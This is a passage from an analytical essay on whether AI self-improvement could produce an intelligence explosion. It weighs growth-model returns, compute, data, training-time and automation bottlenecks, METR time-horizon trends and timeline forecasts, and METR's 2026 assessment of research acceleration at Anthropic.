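The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats as a separate input. If AI became better than any person at choosing what to study, the model would represent this only as a gain in efficiency.

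### A burst that fades

An r below 1 would rule out lasting acceleration, but there could still be a large burst of progress at the start, because full automation would suddenly increase labour. The table above leaves out this burst, since it assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes as long as a doubling does now.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the increase might be. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a researcher a day. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's models, they could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

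If r is again 0.7, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, ten doublings of S would take 45 months at today's pace. If labour suddenly rises tenfold, they take 27 months, even though growth slows with every doubling. If it rises a hundredfold, they take between five and six months. Fitting nearly four years of progress into less than six months would be an intelligence explosion by the definition Chan and colleagues use, even with an r that sceptics would readily accept.

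This calculation favours the optimists. Automation will probably arrive task by task, which would spread the increase over years. Economists have tested these models only on growth of a few per cent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. Still, a sceptic has to argue both that r is below 1 and that the initial increase in useful labour will be modest.

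### Arguments that the loop is weak

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, since most things that grow fast soon slow down.

Accelerating growth has at least one long precedent, however. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rates of the human population and economy had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people. The acceleration lasted until the 1960s, when world population growth began to slow.

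The amount of evidence Thorstad should ask for also depends on r. At r = 1.9, progress becomes ten times faster after software has improved sixteenfold, which takes a year and a half at the recent rate, even without any acceleration. At r = 1.2, the same speedup requires software to improve more than 100,000-fold, with r staying above 1 throughout, so his demand is much harder to meet.

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, written before the first GPT model, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet he said that scientific progress has been roughly steady while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

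The comparison is incomplete because full automation would let advances in AI research quickly enlarge the research workforce. Better science has never done this, since it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, and no discovery has shortened that by much.

Chollet's general view still has supporters. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July 2026 article reprinted in Asia Times, counts him among those who think that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The article notes that AI has disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture while most people's lives have hardly changed. But slow deployment, which Rodney Brooks has documented, could fully explain this limited effect on the economy, so it is poor evidence about how much intelligence helps AI research.

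A computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reached a similar view from complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can do with more resources. Chess shows strongly diminishing returns, and he finds it very plausible that designing machines does too. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth would be barely faster than linear, and he thinks those who expect an explosion have to show why it would be faster than that.

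In that case, each doubling of intelligence would nearly halve the growth rate. But playing chess is a different task from improving a chess program. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the returns to improving chess software, r, at 0.83, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.12 in Tadepalli's reconstruction. With β at 1, each doubling would cut the growth rate by only about 11 per cent. This estimate supports the sceptics' conclusion for chess programs, but by a much smaller margin than the logarithm would.

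The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than it would be if ideas stayed as easy to find.

But r can be above 1 even when costs are rising. For example, if a company triples its annual research spending while its software becomes four times as good, each doubling costs more than the one before, but r is about 1.26. Much of the money also goes to computing power, so the difficulty of finding ideas doesn't fully explain the rising cost.

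The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's own data on research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Judging by benchmark scores, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol should reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He adds that Anthropic's chart of its own research shows AI collaborating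 on or leading more than 90 per cent of the work but completing none of it entirely alone.

These figures are a useful corrective to benchmarks. The flat trend is less informative than it seems, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. More importantly, the figures measure how much research AI can do now, whereas r describes what would happen once AI could do all of the research.

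The next month, Naam published a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which challenged the assumption that large numbers of AI agents would amount to a large research workforce. He argues that more agents get through many problems faster, but in the experiments he cites, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In the growth model, this means λ is low. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1.40, with β still at 1.01, r would be about 0.5.

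This objection points to a weakness in the estimates, because Ho and Whitfill's figures are based on human researchers, who have different training and disagree with each other, while a million copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. The objection is weaker if each generation of AI provides better researchers as well as more of them, as recent generations have.

### "Not yet" and "never"

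A weak loop today could mean that r is low, or that people still do much of the work. The model can separate these explanations if we add a term *a*, the percentage by which research labour rises when S rises by 1 per cent. After full automation *a* is 1, as in the growth condition above. While people still do much of the work, *a* is smaller, because better software does not increase a company's number of people. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(aλ−β), so progress can sustain its own acceleration only when *a* times r is above 1.

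If r is 1.4, this happens once *a* passes 0.71. Until then, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but automating more of the research would eventually change that. If r is 0.7, the product stays below 1 even at full automation.

Suppose Naam is right that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs. If r is 1.4, then *a* is between 0.07 and 0.14 and could still rise a lot. If he means that the loop would be this weak even with AI doing all the research, then r must be between 0.1 and 0.2. That is below all of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, and the only estimate close to it leaves out every innovation that works better at scale. Naam's figure is therefore a much better argument that the loop is too weak now than that it always will be.

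In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues study how strong the loop is now and ask when AI systems will be able to accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Chan and colleagues rely on this work to place today's loop below that threshold, and they think newer systems are probably approaching it. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR has since found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions less exciting explanations, such as a one-time jump.

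The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the loop the way epidemiologists model an infection, with a number that is above 1 if each gain leads to a larger gain in the next cycle. More money and staff can make progress fast even while that number is below 1. If it rises to 1.05, gains grow by at most 5 per cent from one generation of AI to the next, or 22 per cent over four generations, which would be easy to miss.

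A company could also misjudge the feedback loop by looking only at its own gains. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at its rival, which copies the idea or hires the people behind it. Each company would measure 0.7 and conclude that its gains would shrink, but each gain leads to 1.1 further gains across the two companies, so the gains would grow.

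Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r much more accurately and tell whether a weak loop was due to a low r or just to incomplete automation.

Even a reliable estimate of r below 1 would not be enough to support Boris's view through 2140. In Burtsev's model, the returns to an AI method diminish as it nears its limits, but a new architecture or scientific advance can move those limits. Over a century there would probably be several such advances, each with its own easy gains, and r would have to stay below 1 through all of them. An estimate of 0.8 based on today's methods can't establish that. Similarly, an estimate of 1.2 can't establish that r would stay above 1 for the seventeen doublings it takes to make progress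 ten times faster.

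## Limits from compute, data, time and tasks that resist automation

The simplest version of the growth model has only one input, research labour. AI research also takes computing power, data and time, and people may have to keep doing some of its tasks long after AI has taken over the rest. Chan and colleagues discuss all four as possible limits on an intelligence explosion and find the evidence mixed or indirect. Any of them could slow the feedback loop even if r, the returns to research effort, is well above 1. But to rule out an explosion this century, at least one would have to keep preventing one until 2100.

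### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI takes over a share p of research work, measured by the time people now spend on it, and does that share s times as fast as they did. People do the rest at the old speed, and nobody can skip it. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed, a project that used to take 100 days takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of machine work, so research runs about 9 times as fast. Infinitely fast machines would save only another 0.9 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 times.

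| Share of work automated | Speed-up if machines are 100 times as fast | Ceiling, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

The ceiling doubles each time the share of work left to humans halves. Going from 98 to 99 per cent automation therefore doubles the ceiling, just as automating the first half of the work did.

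Even with a ceiling of 10, research at 9 times the present speed would fit a year's work into about six weeks, so the ceiling doesn't refute an intelligence explosion. But a fixed ceiling does rule out lasting acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can no longer grow. For example, if λ and β are both 1 and software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, a tenfold jump in research effort that then holds steady would make software ten times as efficient in about 6 months, compared with 15 months at today's pace. The next tenfold gain would take nearly five years.

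A lot depends on whether the human share keeps shrinking, as it does in Tadepalli's model when AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI takes over 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Three generations would cut the human share from 10 per cent to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64 per cent, and raise the ceiling from 10 to about 156.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In a simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as the share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent fast enough. This is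 a demanding condition, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

People have not been good at guessing which tasks will resist automation. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But designing algorithms also seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it in May 2025. One of its discoveries sped up the training of Google's main language model by 1 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, spent months reducing the time needed to train a small chatbot. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, which within a week cut the time from just over two hours to one hour and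 39 minutes. He said none of its changes was particularly novel, but he had missed them.

In both cases a quick test could show whether a change had worked. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with this kind of work and less with tasks such as designing new network architectures, where checking takes more resources. They warn that the result could be a temporary growth spurt. If two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power one of them needs, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

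However, faster research can also help automate the remaining tasks. At ten times the normal pace, a task that would have taken 20 years to automate takes two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, made this argument in a January 2026 report. The argument gives good reason to think many of these bottlenecks would be short-lived, but it is weaker for tasks that need something faster research can't supply, such as years of observations or a judgement that no test can score.

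### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to try an idea to find out whether it works, and trying it takes computing power. If a company gained a million machine researchers but no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting. They could still use the chips better by designing each experiment more carefully, testing on a smaller scale and stopping early when a run looks hopeless. It is unclear how far this kind of thinking can replace experiments.

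Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a firm raises its compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, more research labour can keep raising output even though the amount of compute is fixed. When σ is below 1, output hits a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, works out the ceilings on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight:

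| σ | Fastest possible software progress on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Small differences in σ matter a great deal. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which researchers at Epoch AI have cited as a reason to expect a software-driven explosion to die out. Davidson finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. He argues that estimates from factories probably exaggerate the bottleneck, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. These are good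 reasons to distrust 0.7, but Davidson's own best guess, a maximum speed-up of 32-fold or more, rests mostly on intuition and conversations with AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could check how strongly the companies had shifted towards it. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that research labour can easily substitute for compute.

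Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments. A software-driven explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

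The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the relevant input is compute, its growing share despite the falling price suggests that the companies were using it in place of people. But if the relevant input is large experiments, the companies spent a larger share on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

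Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The data for the first are somewhat better. But accounting for the size of the largest training run completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were complete.

Both estimates also rest on little data. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of R&D compute and final training runs only 10. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly off, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed the same for a decade.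 The first estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. That is below the threshold of 1, although with equal weights it would still allow progress about 300 times as fast as today's.

Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better algorithms won't relieve the compute limit, because they stretch the compute for experiments and the compute for training by the same factor. If they don't, a company that can trust results at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that a one-off saving like this leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs to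 some extent, but Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

Davidson argues from history against the bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts heavily against a σ near zero, since with such a σ no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. A milder bottleneck could have gone unnoticed because the research workforce grew so much over the same years.

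He put the chance of a software-driven explosion despite compute limits at 10 to 40 per cent, but he defined an explosion strictly: software improvements alone would have to match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year. Much slower progress could still fit years of advances into months. Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that σ may fall as AI labour grows, in which case a burst of rapid progress would fizzle out once σ dropped below 1.

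Even a σ of zero would rule out only an explosion driven by software alone. The total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and better AI brings in money to buy more. Progress would then depend on how fast people can build data centres, power stations and chip factories. Helen Toner of the Georgetown think-tank points out that paying customers also compete with researchers for the same chips. These constraints could turn an explosion lasting months into an expansion lasting years or decades.

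### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of such text is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to show models how to do a task, but this stops helping once the models are better than the experts.

In programming and mathematics, companies get round the shortage of data by having a model attempt a problem many times, checking the attempts with a program, and training the model on the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of this kind of practice. Results in biology are harder to check, because cells take time to grow and a single experiment is often inconclusive. A robot learning to pick up a glass has to practise in real time or in a simulation that models weight and friction accurately, and Rodney Brooks thinks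 current training neglects both.

Much of AI research resembles programming, in that an agent can change a training method, run a short test and read off the score. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, thinks other parts of the work require experience that nobody has recorded. His examples in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* include research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording before training could begin, a failed first attempt, and more time spent learning how to use such data. He thinks these obstacles would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

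Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI models, has run into a similar limit. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, his company needs experts in such attacks, and there are very few. He says hurrying the process just produces "slop".

Davidson answers that people learn from very little data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo needed vastly more data for its cars. A machine that learned as efficiently as the teenager could pick up most skills from a small sample. The comparison slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because the teenager starts with years of experience in seeing and moving, but it does show that much more efficient learning is possible. Someone still has to discover how to do it, and Reed suspects that finding new paradigms is what automated researchers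 will be worst at.

Data limits may therefore determine which abilities improve rapidly first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and refining its own algorithms while getting better at laboratory biology only as fast as experiments allow. People who define an intelligence explosion by its effects on medicine or manufacturing would then date it years later than those who define it by progress in AI research.

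### Time

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to finish a run that long before it can help build the next, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers it has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time and compute as the two major obstacles, and argues that both will slow progress but have plausible workarounds.

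Burtsev calculated how much the length of a development cycle limits growth, assuming that each gain in AI's research ability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next cycle. If a cycle takes three months, gains can grow at most about fivefold in a year, no matter how much research effort goes in. If it takes one month, they can grow about 130-fold. Ord likewise found that capability can't become infinite by a definite date unless the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. But an explosion doesn't have to be that extreme. If AI went through four generations in a year, and each brought as much progress as a whole year does now, progress would be four times as fast as today.

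The three-month length of training runs is also partly a choice. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model in 2019 for 168 hours on 32 chips. Karpathy's chatbot is about as capable, and after the agent's improvements it trained in under two hours on eight chips. Newer chips explain part of the difference. Companies have mostly used such savings to train larger models rather than to shorten runs, but a company with automated researchers would have good reason to choose shorter runs so that it could get their successor sooner. It could also keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, and start a new one less often. Chan and colleagues consider both approaches possible but say it is unclear how far they can go.

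### What could last until 2100

Training time is the limit least likely to delay an intelligence explosion for more than 70 years. Even if every training run took three months, there would be time for nearly 300 successive generations of AI before the end of the century. Data limits could last longer, since some experiments take years. But even if each round of real-world data took three years to collect, there would be time for about 25 rounds, and Reed himself expects a delay of only several years.

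Tasks that resist automation could prevent an explosion until 2100 if there are enough of them. If people still had to do half of all AI research then, the speed-up would never exceed a factor of two, which is too little for an explosion. But this amounts to Clara's position that machines will stay far below human level for a century, which needs its own argument. A human share of a tenth is more plausible, but it would be harder to maintain because research would run at close to ten times today's pace. The remaining tasks would have to resist automation through the equivalent of almost 700 years of work at the present rate, though steeply diminishing returns would make the later centuries of work less productive.

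Laws might also require people to keep doing some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation can leave jobs with humans even when AI could do them as well and as cheaply. If governments required people to review every new system before it helped to build the next, the review would delay each step, and advances in AI would not shorten it while the rule remained in place.

Compute is the technical limit most likely to last. For it to last, useful experiments would have to keep growing with the largest training runs, and AI would have to keep failing to find ways to test ideas with less compute. Chip production would also have to remain hard to speed up, or the hardware loop would eventually supply the missing compute. Brooks's evidence about clumsy robots and slow factories is most relevant here. If all these conditions held, Boris could be right even with r above 1. Whitfill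 and Wu's second estimate gives some support to the claim about experiments, but it comes from four companies over about a decade, during which people did nearly all the research.

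## Short timelines and the measurements behind them

People who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years usually get their dates by extrapolating a trend. They measure something that is growing, estimate its growth rate, decide what level would be enough for an intelligence explosion, and calculate when it will reach that level. They can miss an obstacle at any of these steps, including the choice of what to measure.

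### Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates

Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on trends in computer hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he assumed that a brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. He extended the trend in the price of computing and estimated that a $1,000 computer would match this around 2020. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept to that date.

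Kurzweil's forecast required the software to be developed in the nine years in between, and he couldn't work out from the price of chips whether it would be. His hardware chart would have looked the same if the right methods had been a century away. He was right that computing power would matter, since language models need enormous amounts of it.

Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware growth but gave a range, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Neither man's deadline has passed yet. Vinge considered several routes to such intelligence, including computer networks and closer links between people and machines, so his forecast did not depend on any one of them.

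### From task length to a date

Recent forecasters mostly measure what AI systems can do. Many use time horizons from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

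No single test could have measured AI progress over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right on an old test and their scores on a harder one aren't comparable. The first version of METR's measurement therefore combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One set has 66 short steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while another has problems on which most experts can make progress in 8 hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale according to how long a person needs for each.

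Understanding AI gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On these rounded figures, the time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, but about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The doubling time depends on the years measured. METR (2026) put it at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, using its original tasks.

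To get a date, a forecaster also has to choose the time horizon that would count as automated research. The table starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and assumes a 2,000-hour working year.

| Length of project AI must complete half the time | Date if the horizon doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | April 2028 |
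| One working year | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| 100 working years | October 2030 | April 2034 |

The slower doubling time delays the forecast date for a year-long project by 22 months. Raising the target from a month to a century of work adds between three and six years. A one-year horizon would arrive as late as 2100 only if the doubling time lengthened to about ten years, starting now. No reasonable choice of doubling time or target puts the date in the next century, so a pessimist who accepts the measure has to expect the trend to break.

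Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations predict AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They base this on the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. That trend implies an earlier date. If it continued from Opus 4.6, a project of three working months would be within reach by June 2027, and the time horizon would exceed four working years by mid-2028.

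The date also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. If a model's time horizon at 80 per cent success is a fifth as long as its horizon at 50 per cent, reaching a given horizon at the higher rate would take a little over two more doublings. That adds nine months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower one.

A larger uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay the same. If the faster pace since 2024 came mostly from a new way of training models, it may end once companies have used up the easy gains. If the doubling time is four months until the end of 2026 and seven months from then on, models reach a one-year horizon in September 2029. But if AI speeds up its own development, each doubling should take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and the time falls by 10 per cent with each doubling, models reach a one-year horizon in November 2027, and the horizon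 becomes infinite in June 2029.

Some forecasters extrapolate the share of research that AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. He found near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

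This method makes it especially easy to miss an obstacle near the end. A standard S-shaped curve through those two percentages passes 99 per cent around April 2027, even sooner than Todd's dates. But the curve is symmetrical, so it assumes that automating the second half of the work takes no longer than automating the first. If the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate, the curve will seem accurate until progress slows.

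The best-known short timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In November 2026 thezvi judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, and that full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. By this he meant AI that improves itself without human researchers.

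### What a longer time horizon can miss

A simple calculation shows how much more reliable a model must become to go from a day's work to a year's. Suppose it has an even chance of completing each 12-hour stretch of a project, and any failure ruins the project. Its chance of completing a working month is about 1 in 15,000. To have an even chance of completing the month, it would need a 95 per cent chance of completing each stretch, and for a year it would need 99.6 per cent.

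If long projects are mostly chains of shorter tasks, AI only needs to make fewer errors and catch more of them, and the trend is a reasonable guide. But long projects may also require abilities that day-long tasks don't require and therefore can't test, such as recognizing after six months that a line of work should be abandoned because its results are slightly too good to be true.

The blog Second Thoughts made a related objection in 2025, when people were citing METR's chart as evidence that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. It pointed out that language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, yet were useless for most tasks. It also argued that the chart was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading when the doubling time was seven months, but the faster pace since then has weakened the argument.

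The evidence is mixed on whether the newest systems have this problem. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. They also cite an AI pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. In some situations, AI is now better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A pessimist would once have named this skill as a likely obstacle, since choosing what to try is a large part of research taste.

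METR also has trouble measuring long tasks. The January 2026 version of its task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human times for the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size would shift the dates in the table by only five to eight months, so it matters less than the doubling time.

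A more serious difficulty is that models are failing fewer and fewer of the test's tasks. Once a model completes nearly all the long tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. Scores on such a test can level off while the models keep improving, which looks the same as a stall in progress.

### Stall or acceleration

People can read almost any bend in a chart as confirming what they already believe, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a stall or an acceleration. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice. The capability index in the second row can be the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a similar score.

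| | Stall | Steady progress | Acceleration driven by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Less than one doubling in two years | Doubling time stays about the same | Each doubling is faster than the last |
| Capability index | Only a few points in several years, on tests that models haven't mastered | About the same number of points each year | More points each year, for several years |
| Computing power and staff | Still growing | Growing as before | Growing no faster than before |

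The last row is there because progress can also slow if companies reduce their efforts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. If they did, the charts might flatten even though no one had met a technical obstacle.

The vertical scale on METR's chart is logarithmic, so a straight line already represents very fast growth. According to Understanding AI, the chart, and especially Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, did a lot to create an impression of acceleration. But the middle column is consistent with steady doubling. Acceleration would make the line bend upwards, and one good model is not enough to show that this has happened.

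The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts stay the same. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the overall growth rate rose towards tenfold, without either company needing to grow faster than before.

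A real acceleration can also come from people discovering a better method. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its attempts succeed.

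Scores from Epoch AI fit this explanation. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9 points a year. With reasoning models included, the best score reached 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year since June 2024. People developed reasoning models when AI could do little research, so the speed-up is poor evidence that AI was driving its own progress.

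Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally. The researchers took past results on four measures and fitted several curves to them, including a straight line and a *hyperbolic* curve, which gets ever steeper as it approaches a definite date. They then compared how well each curve predicted results they had held back. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and again attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

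Even a large acceleration would take months to show up in the scores. The uncertainty range for the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the top-scoring model of November 2025, is almost seven points wide. If progress suddenly went from 15 points a year to 30, scores would take more than five months to get seven points ahead of the old trend. Anyone who relied only on released models would notice even later, since companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

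### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

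METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks appeared to match that of the previous two years.

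METR also tried to separate AI's contribution to the speed-up from other causes. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI.

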